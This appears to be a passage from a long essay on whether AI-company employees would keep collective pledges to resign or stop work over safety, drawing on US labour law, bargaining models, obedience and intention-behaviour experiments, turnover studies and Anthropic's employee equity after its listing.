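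The third party could settle such arguments by judging whether the trigger had occurred. One worry in the proposal is that this only passes the problem to someone else. That is partly true, but the third party would have no shares in the company and no friends there to lose, so it would be a much better judge than the signers themselves. The agreement could also use broader wording, such as "a review that a competent outsider would consider adequate", which is harder to evade. The third party would still need evidence from inside the company, and employees who supplied it might lose their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

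### US labour and visa law

Employees in the United States can generally resign together without any union. Labour law matters more to people who want to stop work and keep their jobs, or to bargain before anything goes wrong. The proposal's author was pessimistic about both. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, largely disagreed, and the author came to think a union was possible. The law gives some support to both the author's original view and Bruenig's.

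The National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer to bargain with a union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Decisions about which models to train or which customers to serve normally fall outside that duty. A company may still agree to discuss them, but a union cannot compel it to. The duty does cover pay, which includes unvested equity. A union could demand that shares keep vesting during a strike, that people who leave over safety receive severance, or that the company dismiss people only for just cause. Unlike an individual promise, these terms would reduce what an engineer loses by acting on a pledge, though they would not block a weapons contract.

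The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who have authority to do things such as hire, discipline or responsibly direct others, and who use independent judgement in doing so. The author took this to exclude anyone who leads a research team, but many team leads might not meet that test and would therefore qualify as ordinary employees. The most senior researchers, whose departure would hurt the company most, probably would not qualify, partly because the courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. They could still promise to resign, but the Act would not protect them if the company fired them for it.

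Strikers have limited legal protection. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, though the strikers keep a claim to suitable jobs that open up later. People who strike over an employer's unfair labour practices can generally return to their own jobs. Employees without a union also have some protection. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Court sided with seven workers who were fired for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. Employees who walk out over the danger that a model poses to the public have a weaker claim, because it is harder to present their walkout as a dispute about their own working conditions. Coming to work but refusing everything except safety projects may be the riskiest option in the May proposal, even though it sounds the mildest,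 because the National Labor Relations Act generally does not protect partial strikes.

Legal rights may also give staff little protection. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) argues that employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are negligible. It adds that an employer has to bargain only with its own employees, so the Act gives staff no way to secure a halt across several labs. DeepMind staff in Britain, who voted to unionise in May 2026, come under different law.

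A union would also represent everyone in the group it covers, including people who joined the company to build powerful models quickly. Some people who have talked to lab employees suspect that these employees worry less about safety than their managers do. If so, a union might resist a pause.

Visas make all of this riskier for foreign staff. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or change status, so a researcher fired on the first day of a three-month halt would run out of time before it ended. The union-style proposal suggests that non-profits could hire such people because they are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas. The exemption covers only some non-profits, mainly universities, their affiliates and research institutes. But the cap matters less than the proposal implies, since a worker already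 counted against it can usually change employers without being counted again. The difficulty is finding real jobs for dozens of people within 60 days, because a sponsor cannot pay them to sit idle.

### How bonuses could split a coalition

A company facing a collective pledge does not have to persuade every signer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) models an outsider who wants a committee to vote a certain way and can pay a member more if that member's vote is decisive. It shows that the outsider can get that result at no cost.

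The same trick works against a threshold pledge. Suppose 120 people have signed at one lab and the threshold is 100, so the company needs 21 of them to withdraw. If each would do so for $2 million, buying them out one by one costs $42 million. Instead, the company offers $5 million to anyone whose withdrawal proves decisive and $10,000 to anyone else who withdraws. If exactly 20 others withdraw, a signer's own withdrawal stops the halt, and she receives $5 million for something she values at $2 million. Otherwise, her withdrawal doesn't affect the halt, and she receives $10,000. Withdrawing is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for every other signer, so all 120 withdraw. Because no single withdrawal is then decisive, the company pays each of them $10,000, or $1.2 million in total.

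The offer fails if signers also care about keeping their word. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid breaking a promise will not break it for $10,000. Publishing the names would strengthen this motive, whereas keeping them secret lets people withdraw without embarrassment. But secrecy can also make signers harder to buy off. If the site never gives anyone proof that they have withdrawn, the company cannot tell whom to pay, much as a secret ballot makes it hard to buy votes.

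A company could also approach people in stages. In *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003), a buyer first makes good offers to several members of a group at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with far worse ones. Under some conditions the remaining members can hold out for a while, but they eventually give in. On this model, a company facing a pledge among senior researchers would pay large bonuses to the first few and very little to the others, whose threat would by then be nearly worthless.

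Turner fears that $15 million bonuses would make the remaining members of a coalition doubt one another, but this depends on those members finding out about the bonuses. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can sometimes work when everyone can see them, but not when each person sees only their own offer and doesn't change their beliefs about others' offers after receiving an unexpected one. That assumption about beliefs may not hold here, because a researcher who unexpectedly receives $15 million may well guess that colleagues have too.

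Companies can afford large payments to keep staff. According to Reuters, OpenAI offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to a few top researchers who were interested in joining a rival, and some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus. Google gave selected DeepMind researchers special stock grants worth up to millions of dollars each, according to Victor's *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab*. Both companies were competing with other employers, and neither report describes an attempt to break up a pledge. US law restricts the use of new benefits to discourage protected organising, but a company could say it was only matching a rival's offer.

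A closer precedent comes from 2017, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, as Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Google seems to have used money to keep the whole group rather than split it, though the higher pay may not have been the only reason they stayed.

Competition for staff can also make pledges easier to keep. Reuters reports that Google shortened vesting on some stock packages from four years to three. On a $12 million grant that vests evenly, a researcher who leaves after two years gives up $4 million under the shorter schedule instead of $6 million.

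### The letter that more than 1,200 employees signed

The threshold pledge had no known signers. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing AI development, had 1,324 signers by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The letter warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says society may need the option to buy time, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

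The letter sets no condition or deadline and does not mention resigning, stopping work or speaking out, so a signer could spend the next year making models more capable without violating it.

Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, as thezvi recorded, so most signers were publicly agreeing with their employer. The cautious wording helped to attract them. In thezvi's view, stronger language would have reduced the number of signatures, and Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected that it talked of realising AI's potential when that potential includes killing everyone.

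The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many people would join a work stoppage, but they give a rough idea of what a threshold would require. By Andrew Trask's early count, 546 signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind. If all of them had instead signed the threshold pledge with N at 100, those labs would have qualified. The halt would still have failed, because the pledge would also need 100 people each at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and xAI's staff were missing from the letter.

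Both documents respond to the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. The letter asks a government to change the labs' incentives, while the threshold pledge tries to bypass the labs by coordinating their staff. Appeals to the labs themselves have a poor record. In 2023, an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked them to pause large training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

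Researchers have also influenced their employers without any pledge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, and OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. It is uncertain how much of this the researchers caused, because Curi's sources also said executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. The researchers had not agreed on a trigger or promised to leave, but their employers knew that they were scarce and that rivals would hire them, and this may have put enough pressure on the companies.

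## Experiments: what people predict they will do, and what makes them follow through

People who write tripwires are predicting their own behavior. An engineer who promises to resign over a weapons contract expects to still be appalled by such a contract, and still be willing to act, perhaps three years later. Psychologists have tested predictions like this by describing an uncomfortable situation to one group, asking what they would do, and then putting a second group into the situation without warning. Other researchers have tested ways of getting people to do what they intend. Most participants were students, and none had to give up a career.

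### The gap between intending and doing

Psychologists call the difference between what people say they will do and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. *Implementation Intentions*, an overview on the US National Cancer Institute's website, reports that people act on their good intentions only 53% of the time. Even that figure may overstate the effect of intentions, because it comes from studies that asked people what they intended and later checked what they did. In such studies, someone who already exercises every week counts as following through on an intention to exercise.

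In a stricter test, researchers change people's intentions and measure whether their behaviour changes too. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes a meta-analysis that pooled the results of such experiments. A medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. The effect size (d) was 0.36, meaning that the treated and untreated groups' average behaviour differed by 0.36 standard deviations. If half of an untreated group would act, and the outcome follows a bell curve, about 64 in 100 of the treated group would act.

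So a talk that makes a lab's staff much more determined to quit over some future decision would probably change their behavior less than their determination. But much of this research concerns health habits, where usually nobody is trying to stop the person from following through. An employer does want an employee to give in after refusing a request, so experiments on defiance are a closer match to this situation.

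### Refusing an unethical request

Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues ran one such experiment at VU University in Amsterdam with 149 students, who received €7 or course credit. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome that had cut six people off from all sight and sound. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students and told the participant to write a message persuading the people they had named to sign up. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and it could not mention any harm. He left the participant alone for three minutes to think, then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

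Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 21 (14%) refused to write it, and 14 (9%) reported the study. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, only 4% expected to obey, while 32% expected to refuse and 65% to report it. They guessed that only 19% of average students would obey.

The forecasts about reporting were especially poor. Only 14 students (9%) used the form, although it was anonymous and the mailbox was in the room. Nine of the 14 had also written the message, so they objected in secret while doing the work. The students who defied the experimenter did not differ detectably from the rest on any of the six personality traits measured, but there were only 35 of them, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

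*On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) used nearly the same procedure with 600 students at the University of Palermo, but the experimenter was more openly callous, telling participants that his career mattered more to him than a human being's safety. Of the students who only read about the situation, 86% said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced it did. The researchers also varied the situation to see what would make more people refuse.

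| What the students in Palermo faced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| The basic request | 21% |
| The request, with news that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| The request, after they had refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| The request, plus a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The request, beside two actors posing as students who refused aloud | 76% |

Having two rebels present made far more difference than anything else, while the rise from 21% to 26% could easily be chance. The comparison is not quite fair, because the absent student was only one person and could not show disapproval of anyone who obeyed. Still, it suggests a weakness in the threshold pledge, which would show signers only an anonymous tally for each lab. A tally of 98 colleagues is more impressive than one unnamed student, but it is just as remote. An engineer who wants to keep a pledge may get more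 help from two co-signers who sit nearby than from the tally.

Whether people refuse an order also depends on what they see their peers do. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and about 65% continued to the highest level. When participants first watched several others refuse to go on, 90% refused too, but when they first watched someone continue to the highest level, 92% did the same. An engineer whose whole team stays after the company signs the contract is in a similar position to the participants who watched someone continue.

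The 42% in the table supports Schelling's advice to divide a threat into steps. The students in this group had just refused to help a professor frame a colleague for defamation, and refusing once seems to have made it easier to refuse again. The researchers dropped five students who had agreed to help the professor, but counting all five as obedient would lower the figure only to 40%. An employee who has already objected in writing to something small may therefore be more likely to act over something large, though in Palermo the second request came minutes after the first.

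Inconvenience is another explanation for the 59%. One student thought the research was valuable and refused only because of the meetings. It can be hard to tell whether someone acted on principle or to avoid inconvenience, and the same is true of resignations, particularly when the person leaving has a good offer from a rival.

*On the dynamics of disobedience* also raises the possibility that some students obeyed, despite what people predicted, because they failed to see a moral problem and not because they lacked courage. A question like "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong, which makes the problem obvious to people reading about the situation. A student in the laboratory may simply have thought they were doing the experimenter a favour.

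### Expecting the wrong feeling

People also mispredict their emotions. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview for a research assistant position in which a male interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers told them to write how they would react rather than how they should. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, and 16% said they would walk out.

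The researchers then advertised such a job and interviewed 50 women who believed it was real. The interviewer asked half of them the three questions and the other half equally surprising ones with no sexual content, such as whether people found them morbid. All 25 women in the first group answered every question, and none walked out or reported him. About a third asked why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions.

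The result is hard to attribute to chance, despite the small sample of 25 women. Even if only one woman in eight would have refused, a group of 25 would contain no refusals less than 4% of the time. The two groups differed somewhat, though, since the job applicants were about three years older on average and had chosen to apply.

The women's feelings help explain the result. Of those who imagined the interview, 27% expected to be angry and 2% to be afraid. Of those who went through it, 16% were angry and 40% were afraid. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer, while anger made no measurable difference. The women who got the merely odd questions were less afraid, so ordinary interview nerves can't account for the fear.

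Kristina Diekmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*Would You Stand Up to a Sexual Harasser?*) that women in a real interview are thinking about "just getting through this interview and getting the job". Her team's follow-up paper, *Double victimization*, argues that people judge a passive victim by what they think they would have done themselves, but predict their own behaviour badly. An outsider who despises an AI researcher for staying may be making the same mistake. The paper's first experiment gave 47 students a written scenario, so it could not confirm how women behave in a real interview.

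In another experiment, volunteers hardly felt the expected emotion. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes how Kerry Kawakami and colleagues sat volunteers, none of them black, in a room with a white actor and a black actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then said nothing, made a racist complaint, or used a racial slur. Afterwards, each volunteer chose one of the actors as a partner for a word task.

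Sixty of the 120 volunteers were only told about these events and predicted their reactions. Between 10% and 20% of them said they would choose the white actor as their partner, but 63% of those who were in the room did. Showing a video filmed from the volunteer's point of view did not make the predictions more accurate. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists*, based on an interview with one of the researchers, reports that 25% of the volunteers who read about the events predicted that choice and 71% of those who witnessed them made it.

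The forecasters also expected to be very upset, but witnesses who heard a racist remark were no more distressed than those who heard nothing. The psychologist Diane Mackie told the Yale Daily News that most people "didn't even feel upset". Yong suggests that witnesses may have dismissed the remark as a joke, or that biases they were unaware of influenced their choice of partner. That choice is also an indirect measure, since nobody had to confront anyone. *Confronting intergroup bias*, a later review by Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), concludes that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them, though Kawakami also led the original experiment.

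This is a problem for soft lines. Someone who promises to leave when the company does something intolerable has to judge by their feelings when that has happened, and those feelings may be much weaker than they expect, or may turn out to be fear for their job. With a hard line, they only have to notice an event, such as the company abolishing its safety board, which they can do even if they feel little about it at the time.

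These errors probably run in the same direction at AI companies, but the percentages do not carry over. The students in Palermo had already received their €4 and could have walked out without penalty, so a researcher with a million dollars at stake has much more reason to go along. But the participants had no warning and only minutes to decide, while a researcher can take weeks, consult friends, and reread what they wrote years earlier. The extra time might strengthen their resolve or help them find an excuse. None of these experiments included people who had first pledged to refuse, so they don't measure how much a pledge would have helped.

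The wrongdoing in the Palermo experiment was also unusually obvious, because the experimenter announced that he was hiding a danger to further his career. A company's contract is more likely to permit "all lawful uses", which leaves staff to argue about what that covers.

### Misconduct that grows in small steps

For years, *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) was the standard laboratory evidence that people miss gradual wrongdoing. In the first of its four experiments, 76 people looked at photographs of jars of pennies and approved or rejected another person's estimates of the money inside. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so higher estimates paid more, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly wrong.

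Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw the estimates rise by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Over the last six rounds, both groups saw the same estimates of about $14. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, while the group that had seen the jump approved 24%.

This finding has not held up. It would have been nearly ideal evidence for the worry that a company can move toward weapons work in small steps without losing anyone. But in February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the experiments and that it did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting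 the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

Another team found no such effect among auditors, who judged executives' decisions much the same whether or not the misreporting had built up gradually. The auditors did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone.

People may still fail to add up small steps, as the engineer in the earlier example did, but there is now little experimental evidence that most employees do. Reviewing all the steps together every six months is still an easy precaution, though we don't know how large the risk is.

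### If-then plans

A tripwire has the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Psychologists call this kind of plan an implementation intention and have tested such plans hundreds of times. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* explains the theory that naming the situation in advance helps a person notice it more quickly, and that tying one action to it brings that action to mind when the situation arises, with less need to deliberate.

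*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.65. At that size, if 50 in 100 people without a plan reached their goal, about 74 in 100 people with a plan would. That is a large gain from a one-sentence plan, especially since most comparison groups had the same goal and lacked only the plan.

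In the newest large review, which covers 642 tests, the effect size of making a plan ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. If 50 people in 100 would succeed without a plan, that means between 61 and 75 would succeed with one. Plans worked better when they used the if-then form, when people cared a lot about the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. In tests that clearly used the if-then form, the effect size was 0.43, or about 67 people in 100.

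Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, suspect that this last figure draws disproportionately on laboratory studies in which the researchers wrote the plan for the participants. They analysed whether if-then plans get adults to eat more fruit and vegetables in everyday life. Across 12 comparisons and 2,399 people, those with a plan ate about 0.29 of a portion more a day, or about 23 grams, though this result relied on people reporting their own diets.

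Plans tend to look more effective when studies rely on self-reports. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review of planning and health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it. Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, inflates the averages further. One review of diet planning found an effect of 0.26, which fell to 0.12 after correction for this bias.

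Removing questionable studies can also raise the estimated effect. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an overall effect of 0.31. It fell to 0.18 when the researchers removed small studies with unusually large results, but rose to 0.52 when they removed the studies most at risk of bias. If-then plans probably help, but how much depends a good deal on what people are trying to do.

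According to Melum and Martiny-Huenger, a proper if-then plan needs a cue that the person can perceive and a response they can carry out directly. A pledge that begins "If I lose trust in the leadership" lacks such a cue, because trust fades gradually, with no clear moment to notice. "If the company abolishes its safety board, I will resign" has a good cue, but resigning can't be done directly because it takes a letter, a talk with one's family and perhaps a lawyer. An engineer could add a first step that they can take at once, such as "If I read that the board is gone, I will phone Maria that evening and tell her I am leaving." Rehearsing the plan once or twice a year would probably help too.

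But these plans mainly help people who forget, get distracted or miss the moment, and forgetting is not the problem for an engineer with $900,000 in unvested equity. A plan might raise the chance that someone who is already convinced will resign. In the earlier three-step example, an effect between 0.43 and 0.65 would raise that chance from 60% to between 75% and 82%, and the overall chance from 24% to no more than 33%. A plan would do little for an engineer who has persuaded themselves that the contract falls short of the trigger. The longest diet study also lasted only two years, and an engineer may have to act on an older pledge.

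### Promises to other people

Unlike a plan, which can stay private, a promise gives someone else a reason to expect something. The economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises in 2006 with a game between strangers. The first player can end the game with $5 for each of them, or trust the second player to choose what happens next. The second player can then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first player $12 five times out of six. Because the roll can also leave the first player with nothing, a first player who gets nothing can't tell whether the second took the $14.

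When the players could not communicate, 44% of the second players chose to roll. The share was 67% when the second player could first send a message in their own words. Many of these messages contained promises. Nothing enforced the promises, the players were anonymous, and keeping a promise cost the second player $4.

People might keep such promises because they dislike breaking their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. Christoph Vanberg tested these explanations in 2008 by sometimes swapping partners after the messages. The deciding player knew about the swap and could see what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner didn't know they had been swapped. Players who had made a promise chose the generous option 73% of the time with their original partner, but 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone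 else. Both kinds of partner had reason to expect generosity, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

In 2017, however, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much reason the other person had to rely on a promise, and found that people kept their promises more often when the other person had more reason to rely on them. Both motives seem to be real. In a 2010 follow-up, Charness and Dufwenberg also found that a ready-made promise, which players could only send or withhold, had much less effect than messages they wrote themselves.

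That last result supports the Anthropic researcher who told lovkush that published red lines would become a box-ticking exercise. A standard text gives a company's staff a clear common trigger, but each signer may feel less bound by it than by a promise in their own words. A collective pledge could use common wording for the trigger and also ask each signer to write a personal letter to a few named colleagues who will rely on the promise. The May 2026 proposal to keep every name secret until the threshold is met would rule out such letters, because signers could not know who was counting on them.

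In these games, players knew what keeping the promise required, and anyone who took the $14 knew what they had done. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed in 2007 that this clarity matters, because many people avoid it when they can. Their players chose between two payments for themselves without seeing how each would affect a partner. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. A researcher who never asks to see the Pentagon contract can stay ignorant in much the same way, though unlike the players, they have some justification for saying that it is secret.

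### Putting money at stake

A commitment contract sets an explicit penalty for failure. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could pay their own money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity.

Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. But smokers who received the offer, whether or not they signed, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who received no offer. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their success rate by about 27 percentage points. The effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had any money left to lose.

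A larger American trial had a similar result. In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues offered different programmes to stop smoking to employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and to their friends and relatives. 14% accepted a programme that required a $150 deposit, while 90% accepted one that paid them for quitting without a deposit. Deposits seemed to work better for people willing to make them, but rewards got more people to quit because far more took part. For AI staff, the nearest equivalent to these rewards would be a fund that pays people who resign over safety, or shares that keep vesting after they do. Either would probably attract more employees than a contract that fines them for staying.

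Commitment contracts can also backfire. In a 2020 study, also in the Philippines, Anett John offered bank customers a savings account that committed them to regular deposits and let them choose the penalty for stopping. Average savings rose substantially among those offered the account, but 55% of the people who opened one defaulted and paid the penalty. Judging by John's data, many had chosen penalties too small to keep them making deposits.

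An engineer could easily make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the engineer with a public soft line stayed because leaving cost $300,000 more than staying. A $50,000 forfeit would feel like a serious commitment at signing, but the engineer would still stay, pay it, and perhaps feel that the payment had settled the matter.

The engineer's contract would also need a substitute for the urine test, which settled whether a smoker had smoked. An engineer who stood to lose $500,000 would have a financial incentive to conclude that the weapons contract fell short of the trigger. As in the proposed agreement to resign together, a third party would have to decide, and the engineer would have to choose that party before the company had a weapons contract to sign.

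## Surveys and employment records: intentions to quit or report, and what followed

Nobody in those experiments stood to lose a job. Much of the evidence on people who did comes from organisational psychologists, who ask employees whether they intend to quit and later check which ones left.

### Intending to quit and quitting

In 2000, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner pooled this research in *A meta-analysis of antecedents and correlates of employee turnover*. Intending to quit predicted quitting better than anything else they examined, including unhappiness with the job. Researchers who cite the study give the correlation as 0.38 or 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

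Suppose 20 workers in a group of 100 say they intend to quit within a year, and 20 workers do quit. If intentions were unrelated to quitting, only about 4 of the 20 who quit would have said they intended to. With a correlation of 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting, it would be about 10, and with 0.45 about 11. So roughly half of those who intend to quit do so, and the other departures come from the 80 who had no such plan. The share who follow through is smaller when more workers intend to quit than actually leave. If 30 intended to quit and only 15 workers left, about 11 of the 30 would go, assuming a correlation of 0.38.

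The link between intending to quit and quitting also varies a great deal from place to place. Wong and Cheng (2020), in *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link*, pooled 152 samples covering 216,093 employees in 18 nations to test whether culture could explain the variation. They noted that earlier studies had found the link "not necessarily strong". Wong's university, HKUST (2021), reports that cultural values strongly affect whether people act on an intention to leave. "About half" is therefore a rough guide, particularly for AI companies, which recruit from all over the world.

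All of this evidence concerns ordinary job changes. People mostly leave for better pay, a better manager or another city, often with the next job arranged, and at a time that suits them. Many who say they will leave but stay have had a pay rise, so their staying doesn't show weak resolve. An engineer who has pledged to quit if the company crosses a line has to leave when that happens, whether or not the timing is convenient. A survey might not even count them as intending to quit, because if they expect the company to behave, they could honestly answer that they are "very unlikely" to leave in the next year.

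Ordinary turnover also makes kept pledges hard to detect. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Losing 20% in two years is a little under 1% a month, or around 50 people a month at a company with 5,300 employees, about Anthropic's present size. If a dozen more resigned quietly on principle in the month after a controversial decision, an outsider looking at the totals could easily attribute the increase to chance.

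### Saying you would report wrongdoing, and reporting it

Some employees pledge to speak out rather than quit. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly linked with intending to report wrongdoing than with reporting it. If a company finds that staff with supportive managers are much more willing to say they would report a danger, it should expect a smaller difference in how many of them do.

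This compared studies of intention with studies of action, which is weaker than following the same people from one to the other. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that researchers constantly worry that hypothetical answers don't predict real whistleblowing, but had hardly tested this since 2005. It is hard to test. Of 1,000 employees who say what they would do, perhaps 50 will come across serious wrongdoing in the next year, and the researcher then has to find out what each of them did about it, including those who want to keep it secret.

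Surveys of people who have seen misconduct give much higher rates of reporting than the experiments do. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 86% of US employees who had observed misconduct said they had reported it, up from 69% in 2017. In the Amsterdam experiment, only 9% of students used the form to report an unethical study. Of the surveyed employees who reported misconduct, 79% said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

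The two results are less contradictory than they look. The survey counts telling one's own manager as reporting, and it leaves out anyone who saw wrongdoing but didn't recognise it as such. People also like to remember having spoken up. The survey defines retaliation broadly, from being snubbed to being fired. Such large increases in three years may also reflect changes in who responded as well as changes in their workplaces. The figures still suggest that employees who report usually expect some negative consequences and often experience them.

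Most whistleblowers first try to raise the matter inside their company, as did about three-quarters of the people the US Securities and Exchange Commission has rewarded for tips. Employees who pledge to "speak out" should therefore specify whom they will tell. Otherwise, an employee who mentions a concern to a manager and then drops it could claim to have kept the pledge.

### What unvested equity does to departures

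It is hard to measure how much unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, because companies give the most equity to the people they most want to keep, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) avoided this problem by using a change in American accounting rules, FAS 123-R, which required companies to count the value of employee stock options as an expense. Companies could avoid some of that expense by letting existing options vest before the rule took effect, and 723 firms abruptly did so.

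Their chief executives could then keep 33% more of their options if they left. Their rate of voluntary departure rose from 5% to 21%.

The rule took effect at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial years ended. Jochem and colleagues treat this timing as almost random, since a company's accounting calendar has little to do with whether its chief executive wants to leave. If departures rise soon after each company's deadline, the early vesting is the likely cause. Companies did not choose at random whether to let options vest early, though, and chief executives get more outside offers than most engineers. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 16 in 100 of these executives were staying for options they would have lost by leaving.

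For ordinary staff, equity seems to delay departures more than it prevents them. In *The option to quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied companies that made large option grants to employees at many levels, and found that turnover fell after the grants. To check that the options were responsible, they used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which change how much an employee would lose by leaving but don't result from a company decision. In the third year after the grant year, turnover rose by as much as it had fallen in the previous three years combined. A hypothetical company that normally loses 10 in every 100 employees a year might lose 8 in each of those three years and then 16 in the next.

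*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) directly measured how long employees put off quitting to wait for their options to vest, using vesting dates that were partly random. Option owners' quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. Those who waited delayed leaving by three to five months on average. The rise appeared only among people who quit voluntarily, and it was larger when their options were worth more.

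A delay of that length is one more reason to put a deadline in a pledge. If an employee who pledged to resign over a dropped safety promise leaves four months later with another block of shares, an observer can't tell whether they left because of the broken promise or because they had received the shares. Coxon's case isn't ambiguous in this way, because he gave up his Anthropic equity.

Equity may also weaken a collective pledge. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) uses a mathematical model, not data on real resignations, to examine a firm whose skilled employees are hard to replace. Each departure harms the firm's prospects and tempts others to leave. Vesting equity or a shared bonus pool can reduce this risk, because the people who stay get a larger share when others leave. The effect should be strong in a small start-up or a team with a fixed bonus pool, but weak at a company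 as valuable as Anthropic. If ten people there each forfeited $20 million in equity, everyone else's stake would grow by about 0.02%.

### Equity at Anthropic and OpenAI

The sums at stake are now far larger than the $900,000 in the engineer's example. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reports selling 1.127 billion of them at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) took the totals for staff awards from the final prospectus:

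| Type of award | Shares | Value at $83 | What the holder still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | Pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise them |
| Restricted stock units | 1.03 billion | $85 billion | Stay long enough to meet a service condition |

Restricted stock units are promises of shares, and the holders of these units had not met the service condition when trading began. The units average $16 million per employee across about 5,300 employees. Some of the options may also be unvested, so the average employee could lose more than that by leaving.

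The average, however, is well above what a recent recruit holds. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more, which raises the mean. Share prices also change quickly. At the opening price of $111.50, the average holding of stock units would be worth about $22 million, but by the close on 20 November the shares had fallen to $88.30, which would make it worth about $17 million.

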